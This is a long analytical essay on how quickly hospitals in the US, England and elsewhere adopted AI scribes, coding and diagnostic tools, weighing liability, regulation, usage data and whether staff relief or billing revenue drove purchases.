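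State laws mostly require disclosure and human review. A California law in force since 2025 requires clinics to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their health, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. Texas requires doctors who use AI in diagnosis to tell the patient and to review the records it produces. A federal rule against discrimination requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision tools use traits such as race or sex, and to reduce the risk of bias. None of these rules requires evidence that a tool helps. California's exemption gives clinics a legal reason to have a person approve the output, even if that person reads it quickly.

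### Who takes the blame for a wrong note

A clinician who signs a scribe's draft adopts it as their own record. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, said in 2024 that doctors are responsible for how they use AI. So if a scribe omits an allergy and the patient gets the wrong drug, the patient's lawyer can bring an ordinary malpractice claim, arguing that the doctor should have caught the mistake. The hospital generally still has to pay for the negligence of doctors it employs, but the case will probably focus much more on whether the doctor read the note carefully than on whether the hospital should have bought the scribe.

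Alerts can shift blame in the same direction. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) found that mock jurors were more likely to side with the patient when a radiologist missed something that the AI had flagged. A hospital that installs a flawed predictive model may therefore create evidence against its own doctors whenever they sensibly ignore one of its alerts.

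For *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), Stanford researchers Mello and Guha searched for court decisions about injuries involving software and found very little that dealt with AI. They warned that vendors' contracts may leave hospitals liable and advised hospitals to negotiate over liability. With so few precedents, a hospital lawyer in 2026 can describe the risk but can't reliably estimate its cost.

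As a rough guide, Localio and colleagues found in a 1991 study of New York hospital patients that fewer than 2% of those injured by negligence filed a claim. The illustrative hospital's scribe errors harm ten patients a year, at $50,000 each. If 2% of them sue, the hospital faces one claim every five years. Even if that claim costs the hospital ten times the harm to the patient, it averages $100,000 a year, a tenth of the license fee, while the patients lose $500,000 a year. Such a hospital can be careful about its own legal risk and still expose its patients to more risk than they would accept.

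According to this argument, cautious institutions are more averse to blame than to weak evidence. This fits how quickly hospitals bought tools whose output a professional signs off. It also fits the lack of figures from the three scribe rollouts on how many errors doctors caught, which a hospital worried mainly about patients would want to know. But a manager who believes that a doctor's review makes a draft safe would buy the same tools. The two motives are hard to tell apart until hospitals have to decide about AI whose output nobody signs.

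Lawsuits so far suggest that hospitals face more legal risk from recording patients without consent than from errors in their notes. In November 2025, a patient sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego hospital system, claiming that it had used Abridge to record visits without consent. The complaint also alleges that the software added false statements to patients' notes saying they had agreed to be recorded. California law allows damages of $5,000 per violation without proof of injury, so 10,000 unlawful recordings could in theory cost $50 million. Hospitals therefore have a stronger legal reason to improve their consent forms than to measure errors in their notes.

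### England and the European Union

England sets requirements for scribes that American hospitals don't have to meet. In April 2025, NHS England, which then ran the health service there, issued guidance saying that software using generative AI to summarize a visit is likely to be a medical device. It told hospitals and clinics to use only products registered with the medicines and devices regulator, in at least the lowest risk class. The supplier must document the product's hazards, and the organization that deploys it must do its own safety assessment.

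The English rules fall far short of requiring a trial. Makers of most devices in the lowest class declare their own compliance, and nobody has to show that patients do better. In June 2025, NHS England warned that clinicians were widely using AI scribes that didn't meet the requirements. NHS hospitals also earn little or nothing from a fuller note of an ordinary visit. Doctors who used these scribes anyway probably cared more about relief from typing than about regulation or revenue.

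The European Union has regulated more but delayed its rules. Its AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, check their training data, keep technical documentation, provide for human oversight and meet accuracy standards. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, for systems on the Act's own list, such as software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. The date for AI built into products that other safety laws cover is August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in the National Law Review. As passed in 2024, the Act included many medical devices in that group.

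During the delay, Europe's ordinary device law still applies. Under that law, software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs approval from an outside body, even if a doctor can check its reasoning, so the law covers much of the decision support software that Congress exempted. The AI Act's duties would add little evidence about outcomes, because a company can meet all of them without running a trial on patients.

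### Whether trials can keep up with monthly updates

People who oppose a trial requirement argue that the product tested would no longer exist by the time the trial ended. If software changes every month, it will be 24 versions newer at the end of a trial that enrolls patients for two years. If the tool does help, waiting also delays that benefit, as it did for the illustrative hospital choosing a scribe.

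The FDA accepts part of this argument. On August 18, 2026, it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) summarizes. The agency doubts that a review before sale can fully assess a device whose answers vary and whose underlying model may change. Under its alternative, which resembles the way doctors qualify, the device would first take benchmark tests, comparable to board exams. The company would then confirm that the device works in practice, for example by running it on real cases without showing anyone the output, or with a randomized trial for the riskiest uses.

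The FDA would want more proof for devices that act more independently or could do more harm by mistake. Prescribing an antibiotic for confirmed strep throat without a doctor would be less risky than ordering a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke. In exchange for accepting more uncertainty before sale, the agency would expect repeated benchmark tests, clinicians' reviews of sampled cases and monitoring for declining performance. A company could also describe planned changes in advance to avoid applying again for each one.

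Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation expert, doubts that the FDA will accept later data in place of earlier proof. The agency has offered to do so before but has been reluctant to follow through (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026). The FDA's paper isn't even draft guidance, and some of the monitoring might need new legal powers. The American Hospital Association sent its recommendations on October 19, the day comments closed (AHA News, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026). Any rules that follow would cover devices, so they wouldn't apply to a scribe that counts as administrative support.

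Monthly updates are a strong objection to trials of a particular version's accuracy, but a weaker one to trials of whether scribes worsen notes or reduce clinicians' evening work, because an update seldom changes a scribe's purpose. The objection also applies to hospitals' own checks. Nearly every organization in the KLAS survey evaluates a tool before deploying it, and after a few updates that evaluation is as out of date as any trial.

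Monthly monitoring could take about half of one clinician's time. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether an update has doubled the share of drafts with a serious error, from 1% to 2%. If clinicians compare 1,000 random drafts a month with the recordings, they should find about 10 errors at the old rate and 20 at the new one. If the hospital investigates whenever they find 16 or more, it would catch the doubling in the first month about 84% of the time. When the rate hasn't changed, it would have a false alarm about one month in 20. At five minutes a draft, the checking takes 83 hours a month. A large health system can afford that, but a small hospital would need to share the work with others.

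Checking the notes requires the recordings. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) found few independent studies of how accurate these tools are, and noted that some of them may not store recordings or transcripts. Deleting a recording protects the patient's privacy, but leaves the hospital with nothing to check the signed note against.

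## The view that adoption is shallower and slower than it looks

Skeptics doubt that hospitals adopted AI quickly, at least in any sense that matters to patients. The rival explanations, which are relief, revenue, vendors and weak regulation, all assume that they did. The skeptics say hospitals bought a great deal of AI, but clinicians use it for a minority of patients, and most of the AI they use writes notes. Diagnostic software has spread about as slowly as new medical practices usually do.

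### From 81% to 28%

The American Medical Association reported in *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) that more than 80% of physicians now use AI professionally. Garewal (2026), in *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*, put the figure at 81%, up from 38% in 2023. Both reports draw on the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which 1,692 doctors answered in January and February.

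The AMA listed 17 uses of AI, from visit notes to help with diagnosis, and asked doctors which they had brought into their practice. Of those who answered, 72% picked at least one. The AMA's total of 81%, which its own chart labels "any awareness or use", adds another 9% who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered and may not use any. The 2023 survey didn't offer "not sure" as an answer, so the fairest comparison is 38% in 2023 to 72% in this survey, which is still close to double.

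Even 72% is a generous measure of what hospitals' purchases have achieved, because it counts doctors who use AI for only one task. The most common use, at 39%, is summarizing medical research and standards of care, which a doctor can do with a chatbot that no hospital bought. In its July 2026 report on AI for notes and coding, GAO cited a narrower figure from the same survey, that 28% of doctors used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024.

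The AMA ran those two surveys between one and two years apart, so use grew by 3.5 to 7 percentage points a year. Use of the nine proven procedures that Balas and Boren examined grew by an average of 3.2 points a year, and use of cholesterol screening grew by nearly 6. By this measure, AI for documentation is an ordinary medical innovation that is spreading fairly quickly.

But the 28% probably undercounts doctors who use scribes. The AMA listed discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes as a separate use, which 30% of doctors picked, and a doctor whose scribe drafts progress notes might have ticked only that option. Only about a quarter of the respondents worked in hospital practices, so the survey is also a rough guide to what hospital doctors do.

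The headline figures for hospitals also show less adoption than they seem to. TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools* reports that 62.6% of hospitals on Epic's EHR had adopted scribes in 2025, but those hospitals made up only 42.4% of the hospitals in the study. The study therefore shows that about 27% of American hospitals had a scribe, plus an unknown number that used other EHRs. According to Garewal, the 75% AI adoption reported for 2026 in a poll of 120 health systems includes systems that only plan to install AI.

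### Counting visits instead of clinicians

Many surveys count a doctor who tried a scribe once as a user, just like a doctor who records every patient. Merlino and colleagues prefer to measure the share of eligible visits in which a clinician uses the scribe. They report that published studies put the share of clinicians who adopt a scribe at 20% to 42%, and that some of those studies count anyone who has ever used one. The share of visits matters because the benefit depends on it. Mass General Brigham reports that clinicians who used a scribe in more than half of their visits had twice the reduction in total time in the record, although the tool may also suit frequent users better.

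Inova, a health system in Virginia, gave an AI scribe to the staff of its 14 emergency departments. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) found that half of the clinicians used it between May 2024 and June 2025, but for only 8.6% of all notes. The typical user used it for about one note in six, and nobody used it for every note. Kashiouris and colleagues suspect that clinicians reserve the scribe for patients who can give a clear history. The scribe needs a conversation to record, and patients who arrive unconscious can't have one.

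| Rollout | Clinicians who had tried the scribe | Share of notes or visits | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt, end of March 2025 | About half | 20.1% | Every outpatient and emergency visit |
| Inova, May 2024 to June 2025 | 50.5% | 8.6% | Every emergency note, including ten months when only 31 clinicians had access |
| Cleveland Clinic, after a year | 79% | 70% | Only clinicians who had used it at least 50 times |

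The Cleveland Clinic's 70% stands out largely because it leaves out clinicians who never took up the scribe. If they see as many patients as the rest, the scribe covers at most about 55% of all eligible visits. That's still the best result of the three, and it followed a year of dashboards and reminders. Vanderbilt pushed less, and Wright and colleagues found that the number of active users there approached a plateau within 11 weeks. Some doctors kept copying the previous note forward, and others decided that the scribe couldn't handle patients with many complicated problems.

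Newer data suggest that use deepens with time. By February and March 2026, 202 of 414 Inova clinicians were active users, still about half, but 77% of those active users now relied on the scribe for more than 40% of their notes. Kashiouris and colleagues at one point describe this as 77% of the emergency clinicians, about double the actual share of 38%.

A poll on August 4, 2026 by the Medical Group Management Association, whose members run doctors' practices, found the same deepening. *AI use expands, leaders shift attention to measurement* (Harrop, 2026) reports that AI played some role in visits at 83% of practices, up from 71% a year earlier. The share of practices using it in more than a quarter of visits rose from 24% to 45%, and the share using it in more than three-quarters rose from 7% to 17%. If each practice is placed at the middle of its band, the average is about a third of visits,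 up from a fifth in 2025. The bands are wide, so the true average for 2026 could be anywhere from 20% to 48%, and the 189 replies are managers' estimates. Even 48% of visits is far below the 83% of practices that use AI in at least some visits.

But counting visits also produces the best evidence against the skeptics. *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* tracks a hospital network where the scribe went from 2.7% of all outpatient consultations in September 2024 to about 31% in December 2025. That's roughly 21 points a year, more than six times the average that Balas and Boren found. The measures are similar, since Balas and Boren counted patients and this study counts patients' visits. One network that published its success can't represent a country, but its adoption was very fast by the skeptics' own like-for-like comparison, which makes AI look ordinary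 in the AMA's data.

### AI that helps to diagnose

The skeptics have a stronger case on diagnosis. In the AMA survey, the share of doctors using AI to assist with diagnosis, including anything from a cleared imaging product to a chatbot, rose from 12% in 2024 to 17% in 2026. Youn counted 1,430 authorized AI devices on the FDA's list in March 2026. Yet 82% of the hospitals that used FDA-cleared imaging AI in 2022 used just one or two products, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025). Those data are four years old, so the typical number may be higher now.

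ICCN's *The Deployment Has Already Happened* (2026), a newsletter article for intensive care staff, gives a starker figure, reporting that less than 15% of cleared AI devices are in routine use at the hospitals that bought them. It credits this to *The State of Clinical AI Report (2026)* by Goh, Rodman and colleagues (2026) at ARISE, a research network at Stanford and Harvard, but its footnote leads to an article in the *Harvard Science Review*. The report's overview of deployment counts more than 1,200 cleared tools and notes that only a minority went through peer-reviewed evaluation, but it gives no rate of routine use. Stanford Medicine's summary of the report doesn't give one either.

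The ARISE report reviews other people's studies, so a figure like this would have to come from a separate survey of hospitals, and ICCN doesn't name one. ICCN calls the number "directional rather than precise". It may be about right, but it is too poorly sourced to support an argument until the survey is found.

Payment is one likely reason for the slow uptake. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) argues in *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026) that fee-for-service holds back the most valuable clinical AI and raises costs where hospitals do adopt it. Computer-aided mammography fits this argument, since it became standard once Medicare paid extra for it. Diagnostic software can therefore spread quickly, with or without good evidence, when someone pays for each use.

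Predictive models are harder for skeptics to dismiss because they inform care directly, and 92% of the hospitals that had any in 2024 used them to flag at-risk inpatients. But an EHR can calculate a risk score for every patient in the background, so this figure is weak evidence of how often nurses or doctors act on the scores.

### England's chest-imaging program

England's National Health Service (NHS) was slow to adopt diagnostic AI even after it addressed two common obstacles, lack of funding and the need for regulatory approval. In July 2023, NHS England launched a £21 million fund for AI that helps read chest scans, partly to find lung cancer earlier. The money went to 12 regional imaging networks covering 66 of the country's 124 acute trusts, which run its hospitals. Suppliers had to meet the medicines and devices regulator's requirements before they could bid.

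Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues followed ten of the networks in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, a study led from University College London. They interviewed 51 people, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents. NHS England had expected contracts to be signed by November 2023 and clinical use to begin in December. The three networks the researchers studied most closely signed contracts in March, May and September 2024. AI was running in 24 of the 66 trusts by November 2024 and in 43 by June 2025, so 23 trusts were still waiting 18 months after the planned start.

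Most of the delays had mundane causes. Each network received between four and nine bids, and some of the evaluators doubted they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart. Losing companies asked for explanations, alleged bias or brought legal challenges. The networks had no authority to sign contracts for their trusts, so in some regions one trust signed and the rest joined, while elsewhere every trust did its own paperwork. Then each hospital had to connect the software to its IT systems, satisfy its governance committee and find time to train radiology staff during a busy winter.

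Ramsay and colleagues describe no network that waited for a trial to show that patients would benefit. Results from the closest thing to such a trial came out in March 2026, when at least 43 trusts had already gone live. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led it, announced that using AI to move abnormal chest X-rays up the queue at five NHS trusts hadn't led to faster lung cancer diagnosis, although it did speed up radiologists' reporting. The trial tested only that way of using AI, so it doesn't show that the English program failed. But England still bought AI before the evidence was in, even though it was slow to adopt it. Delays caused by contracts and IT can look like caution from outside, but any protection they give patients is accidental.

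### Why institutions might set the pace

The English program went much as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would have predicted. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that we should think of AI as a world-changing technology like electricity or the internet, rather than as something like a new species. They separate three stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products, such as an AI code editor. In diffusion, people and organizations adopt the products and rearrange their work around them.

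Each stage moves at its own speed, and test scores mostly measure invention. When a model passes a medical exam, it shows that the methods improved, but this is weak evidence that a product built on the model will help on a ward. Narayanan and Kapoor think that diffusion in safety-critical work trails technical capability by decades, because there is a limit to how fast organizations, professions and regulators can change. If they're right, a better model does little to speed up adoption at a hospital whose bottleneck is a procurement panel.

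AI scribes are the obvious difficulty for this thesis. The share of American hospitals with generative AI in the EHR nearly doubled in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that buying a product is only the start of diffusion, which the visit counts at Vanderbilt and Inova support. They could also reply that a scribe isn't safety-critical, so their thesis never predicted that it would spread slowly. The second reply is risky because if every tool that spreads fast is then classed as not safety-critical, no evidence could count against the thesis. The thesis would be much more useful if they said in advance which tools are safety-critical.

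In a February 2026 paper on AI agents, Narayanan, Kapoor and several coauthors propose that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). An agent that fills in 95% of insurance forms correctly is accurate, but it is unreliable if it gets a form right on Monday and the identical form wrong on Tuesday. A hospital then can't predict which forms to check. On this view, rising accuracy scores don't prove that hospitals will soon hand work over to agents.

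It predates the August 2026 scribe data by six months, so it doesn't cover them. They may reply more fully in their book, which they planned to finish in late 2026 and publish in 2027, according to their newsletter, now also called AI as Normal Technology. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. That could explain why so many people read it, but it has no bearing on how quickly a hospital can change.

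### Whether a note counts as care

Much of the skeptical case depends on treating notes as paperwork, but the next clinician, who wasn't in the room, relies on them. If scribes and billing software were as harmless as a new phone system, hospitals would never have been reckless, because the tools that could hurt someone spread slowly. A scribe's mistake can hurt someone too. Suppose a patient mentions that she stopped taking her blood thinner a month ago, and the scribe leaves it out. A surgeon who reads the record may postpone her operation for no reason, and an emergency doctor may misjudge her risk of a stroke.

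GAO says inaccurate AI notes could harm patients, and some British family doctors have seen errors that could do so. *Ambient AI in primary care* reports an August 2025 survey of 1,003 of these doctors, in which 14% used an AI scribe. Of those users, 14% described errors with significant to critical implications. The survey also supports the skeptics' view that adoption is slow, since 46% of the doctors had no plans to use a scribe.

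Doctors also wrote bad notes before AI. Some of the worst come from copying old text forward, which can keep a canceled prescription or a mistaken diagnosis in the record for years. At Inova, 9.4% of AI-assisted notes contained copied text, compared with 18.3% of other notes. So an AI scribe might remove old errors while adding new ones. Kashiouris and colleagues didn't check whether the notes were accurate, so the scribes may have added more errors than they removed, or fewer.

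The argument about speed only requires that notes affect treatment. Hospitals did start using a tool that affects care before anyone had good evidence about its effect on patients. Judging by the visit counts, though, they used it in perhaps a third of visits, not the four-fifths that the headlines imply.

### A count that would settle it

Both sides could accept measuring adoption as the share of all eligible cases in which AI output entered the signed record or reached the clinician before a decision. The data should come from software logs in a random sample of hospitals, including those that never bought the tool, and should cover clinicians who never opened it. The Cleveland Clinic's 70% figure excludes clinicians who never opened the scribe, which is one reason it's so high.

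"Eligible" needs a definition for each kind of tool. For a scribe, it could mean every outpatient visit, including those where the patient declines recording. For an imaging device, it could mean every scan of a type the FDA cleared the device to read, and a scan would count only if the radiologist had the AI's result before signing the report. For a predictive model, only alerts that a clinician opened should count, not scores that nobody looked at.

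Balas and Boren's threshold, use in half of eligible patients, is a reasonable test of adoption. Cholesterol screening, the fastest of their procedures, took almost nine years to reach it at its average pace. Large American rollouts of AI scribes began in late 2023, so scribes will have spread faster than cholesterol screening if they are used in half of eligible visits nationally before the middle of 2032. If most hospitals have a scribe by then but use it to draft only a quarter of their notes, the skeptics will have been right that adoption is shallow. The same test should apply to cleared imaging devices, with each one timed from the year it went on sale.

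Vanderbilt already counts this way, so its 20.1% figure is more informative than most national surveys. Epic could do the same for the 44% of American hospitals that use its records system. Even without Epic, the American Hospital Association could ask in its yearly technology survey what share of last month's visit notes began as an AI draft.

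## Whether relief or revenue better explains who adopts

Software logs could show how much clinicians use AI scribes, but not why hospitals bought them. The two main motives, relief for staff and more revenue, predict different buyers. If hospitals wanted relief, those with the most patients per employee should have bought first, and scribes should also have spread in countries where hospitals aren't paid more for detailed notes. If they wanted revenue, the most profit-minded should have bought first and should lose interest once insurers stop paying for the extra detail. So far, relief better explains why hospitals wanted scribes, and money better explains which of them could buy early, though the evidence for both explanations is weaker than their proponents admit.

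### Which Epic hospitals have a scribe

*Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (Graetz and a colleague, 2026) has the best data on buyers and is the source of the 62.6% figure for hospitals on Epic's EHR. The two Emory University researchers had no outside funding and reported no conflicts of interest.

The researchers started with the 6,561 hospitals enrolled in Medicare in June 2025. Using the American Hospital Association's surveys and Epic's customer list, they identified 2,784 that ran Epic. Epic's Showroom marketplace listed 12 ambient products, and Epic let the researchers see which health systems had installed one or were installing it. They counted all 1,744 hospitals in those systems as adopters. Then they estimated how adoption varied with each hospital characteristic while holding the others constant, so that differences in size, for example, wouldn't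 distort a comparison of busy and quiet hospitals.

| Epic hospitals | Adjusted share with a scribe |
|---|---|
| Quarter with the lightest workload per employee | 61.7% |
| Quarter with the heaviest workload per employee | 73.1% |
| Quarter with the lowest operating margins | 58.0% |
| Quarter with the second-highest operating margins | 68.7% |
| Quarter with the highest operating margins | 67.6% |
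| Nonprofit | 70.2% |
| Government-owned | 45.0% |
| For-profit | 28.8% |

Hospitals with more workload per employee were more likely to have a scribe, which fits both the relief and revenue explanations. A scribe earns more at a busy hospital because the license usually costs the same however many patients a doctor sees. The illustrative doctor with 240 visits a month brings in $485 extra, and one with 300 visits would bring in $606. The workload measure is also a crude guide to how long doctors spend typing, because it adds outpatient visits to inpatient days and divides by all staff, including cleaners and cooks.

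Comparing hospitals by ownership separates the two motives better. For-profit hospitals can bill the same codes as nonprofits, and their owners keep the profit. If scribes reliably brought in hundreds of dollars per doctor per month, for-profit hospitals should have adopted them the most. Instead, their adoption rate was less than half that of nonprofits, and no other gap in the study is nearly as large. Graetz and a colleague suggest that one reason may be differences in hospitals' willingness to accept upfront costs for an uncertain return. If that's right, for-profit managers had the most to gain from extra billing but didn't think scribes would reliably produce it.

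There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on the 28.8%. Only about 330 of the Epic hospitals were for-profit, and they probably belong to far fewer companies, so one large chain's decision could change the rate a lot. The sample also leaves out for-profit hospitals on other record systems. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) lists the for-profit chain HCA Healthcare among the early users of a scribe from Augmedix. And a hospital collects a doctor's visit fees only if it employs the doctor, so a hospital that relies on independent doctors has little revenue or staff retention to gain from a scribe.

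For-profit hospitals might also pursue revenue with software that searches finished charts for diagnoses to add to the bill. This software doesn't need to record visits, and the Emory researchers counted only ambient products, so their count excludes it. Their data therefore count against revenue as the simple explanation for the adoption of scribes, but not for the adoption of the billing AI that spread so fast in 2024.

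The data on margins also fit the revenue view poorly. Hospitals that are losing money need extra revenue most, but those with the lowest margins were about 10 percentage points less likely to have a scribe than those in the top two quarters by margin. The most likely reason is that richer hospitals can afford the licenses and the staff to install them. The scribes probably didn't cause the higher margins, because the financial data come from 2023 or earlier. Ability to pay matters under either motive, since a hospital that only wants to help its doctors also has to pay for the scribes.

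The study's main weakness is that it gives every hospital in a health system the same answer. If a system with 20 hospitals is installing a scribe in one clinic, all 20 count as adopters, so the 62.6% adoption figure is probably too high. The data also can't show a difference between the busiest and quietest hospitals in a system, though the relief view predicts one. The researchers' statistical tests allow for hospitals in the same system being alike, but the study still compares the decisions of health systems, and there are far fewer of those than 2,784.

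### Bills went up

If hospitals bought AI scribes for revenue, their bills should have risen afterward. Bills have risen, but the studies that show this give only weak evidence linking the rise to AI, and the best-known ones come from insurers.

Wennberg and colleagues work for Blue Health Intelligence, which is owned by the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), a federation of insurers, and some of its members, according to BenefitsPRO (2026). They studied claims for hospital stays from April 2022 through March 2025, in plans covering about 62 million people. They estimated what the stays would have cost if the share of admissions that hospitals billed as complex, and so at a higher rate, had stayed at its 2022–2023 level. Inpatient costs per member rose about 9% from 2023 to 2024, and they attribute about a fifth of that increase to heavier coding.

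The complex share rose by 13.1 percentage points, to 59.8%, in the tenth of hospitals with the biggest jump, and by 4.2 points in the rest. The researchers take this as a sign that something changed quickly at a minority of hospitals. They point to the timing of AI rollouts and to press releases, but they didn't measure which hospitals used AI.

Their own quarterly figures show that the trend began before the first large scribe rollouts. By the third quarter of 2023, the complex share at the fast-rising hospitals had already risen 4.7 points, more than a third of the total increase. The rise then sped up by about half, so AI may have accelerated something hospitals were already doing. The researchers also cite government and academic studies that found the same kind of trend in the 2010s, when people did the coding by hand.

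Insurers' favorite example is childbirth, where anemia diagnoses rose much more than transfusions. At the hospitals where the diagnosis grew fastest, it went from 4.0% of maternity admissions to 12.3%, while transfusions rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. At the other hospitals, the diagnosis went from 7.9% to 8.2%. The first half of the increase at the fast-growing hospitals brought them to about the rate at the other hospitals, which looks like catching up on a diagnosis they had been missing, but the rest is harder to defend that way.

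A transfusion is also a poor test of whether the anemia was real. Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association, a professional body for hospital finance staff, objects in HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) that doctors treat many cases with iron instead. One Blue Cross insurer checked the charts at a hospital system where the diagnosis had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity admissions, and found that fewer than 20% of the cases met clinical criteria. That is the strongest evidence of false coding in these studies, but it covers only one system, which the insurer picked because it was an outlier, and the insurer's own obstetrician helped with the audit.

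The dollar figures have lost their caveats as people repeated them. BCBSA's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* gives $663 million in inpatient spending that "may be tied" to AI coding tools and at least $1.67 billion in outpatient spending that may be linked to more aggressive coding. The finance association's news story reported these as $2.3 billion that AI "drove". In September 2026, BCBSA published an estimate of $942 million in extra costs over two years (LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026) reports that about 70% of these extra costs came from secondary diagnoses, which software can sometimes find from a single lab value. Razia Hashmi, a BCBSA vice president, conceded that some of the increase may be correct coding but thought upcoding, meaning billing for more than the care justifies,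 was more likely (Muoio (2026), in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*).

Data on office visits, where scribes are mostly used, better identify who used AI but lack a comparison group. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* covers six large health systems that had publicly announced scribes, using claims from all types of insurer from 2018 to 2024. Trilliant, an analytics company that published the study itself, advises hospitals, insurers and drug companies, so its customers include both billers and payers. At the six systems, the share of visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for returning patients and 12 to 20 points for new patients.

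Those are big increases, but most of the period was before the systems adopted scribes, and the billing rules changed in 2021. Trilliant's earlier research found that the share of level 4 visits across physicians' offices rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023. The comparison is loose because that research covers only one visit level and one year less, but it suggests that a good part of the change at the six systems would have happened without scribes.

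Trilliant Health argues that the rise is unlikely to be fraud because fraud would require a conspiracy between vendors or between doctors at unrelated systems. That argument is weak, because nobody has to conspire if every hospital buys similar software under the same payment rules and every vendor tunes its product to capture billable detail. Trilliant's point that insurers could check the bills against the recordings is stronger, at least where the vendor has kept the recordings.

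### What the researchers without a stake have found

The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a nonprofit that evaluates health technology, is more neutral than the insurers, but its evidence isn't much better. Its April report, *Administrative AI* (2026), states flatly that AI is raising billing intensity and inflating medical spending. The report came out of a closed January workshop for hospitals, insurers, investors and developers, and it acknowledges that claims data lag too far behind to show the full effect. Insurers at the workshop said that coding intensity rose as soon as hospitals turned the tools on. Caroline Pearson, PHTI's head, told STAT that even the providers agreed in private that scribes raise coding intensity, "One hundred percent" (Trang (2026)). Her account is secondhand, but hospitals have no reason to say this unless they believe it.

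The institute's most quoted number, $1,004 a month, comes from a KLAS report on Suki's customers, so it isn't independent support for the KLAS figure of up to $1,000. The October report, *Driving Adoption of High-Value AI in Healthcare*, repeats the institute's case against fee-for-service and points out that AI could do work that now needs scarce staff, according to *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste* (Pennic, 2026). The April report estimates that a scribe saves each physician about two hours a year. If so, managers who bought scribes to free up their doctors' evenings got very little, though doctors may value the lighter mental load more than the time saved.

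Paige Nong and Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota made a similar argument in a January 2026 commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, which had a grant from the National Institute for Health Care Management (NIHCM) Foundation and presents no new data. In NIHCM's *Exclusive Interview with the Researcher*, Neprash says that scribes could lower spending if fewer burned-out doctors quit, but that most scribes now come with billing tools that push spending up. For example, a scribe might turn a free preventive checkup into a visit about a medical problem, and the patient would find out when the bill arrived. She also puts the price at $300 to $500 per user per month, well above Sacra's estimate of $208 for Abridge.

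Nong and Neprash are now using Medicare claims from across the country to compare clinicians' billing before and after their health systems adopted scribes. They plan to separate the effect of seeing more patients from the effect of billing each visit at a higher level. The same foundation is paying for the study, and McDill (2026), in *New research study will provide the first rigorous, nationwide evidence*, gives December 2026 as the completion date.

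Even a perfect claims study couldn't settle why hospitals adopt scribes, because a hospital that bought them only to help its doctors would also end up with fuller notes and higher bills. A manager can also want both relief and revenue. At least one hospital wanted both, since the McLeod evaluation ranked vendors partly on billing quality.

### The hospitals' reply

Hospitals say their bills rose because their patients are sicker and their coding is more accurate. The American Hospital Association (AHA), the hospitals' lobby, points in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) to an aging population, more chronic disease and the move of simpler cases to outpatient clinics, which leaves harder cases in the wards. It also cites changes in coding guidelines and hospitals' legal duties to code properly. Vendors of billing software also told LaPointe that their tools correct years of under-documentation.

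Aging and the loss of simple cases must explain some of the rise, since they would raise the complex share gradually at most hospitals, and at 90% of hospitals it rose by only 4.2 points. But they can't easily explain why the share rose three times as fast at the other tenth, or why one system's anemia diagnoses went up eightfold in two years while its neighbors' hardly changed.

The association's main statistic is that hospitals' case-mix index, which the association calls a standard measure of how sick patients are, rose about 5% from 2019 to 2024. But the index is an average of the payment weights of the groups that hospitals' own codes put patients in, so it also rises when hospitals code the same patients more heavily. A better test would use something the coders don't control, such as lab results or death rates.

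The association also accuses insurers of hypocrisy, since they describe their members as sicker when Medicare pays them for it. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission reported in 2025 that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to private Medicare plans. The complaint is fair, but it has no bearing on whether the hospitals' codes are accurate.

Kaiser Permanente, which ran the largest early rollout of AI scribes, had a financial reason to want fuller notes. Medicare pays its plans more for members with more recorded diagnoses, and Kaiser agreed to pay $556 million to settle federal allegations about its coding, as Trilliant Health notes. Its rollout is therefore not a clean test of the relief explanation, even though Kaiser is both insurer and provider and billing visits at a higher level mostly moves money within the organization.

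### Britain and Singapore

Britain is a better test because general practices there are paid mostly by the number of patients on their lists, so a fuller note earns them little. *Ambient AI in primary care* reports an August 2025 survey in which 14% of family doctors used a scribe. Given how their practices are paid, these doctors were mostly not after revenue. Of those users, 80% said it cut their documentation time and 70% said it reduced their mental workload. Another 39% of all respondents didn't use a scribe yet but intended to.

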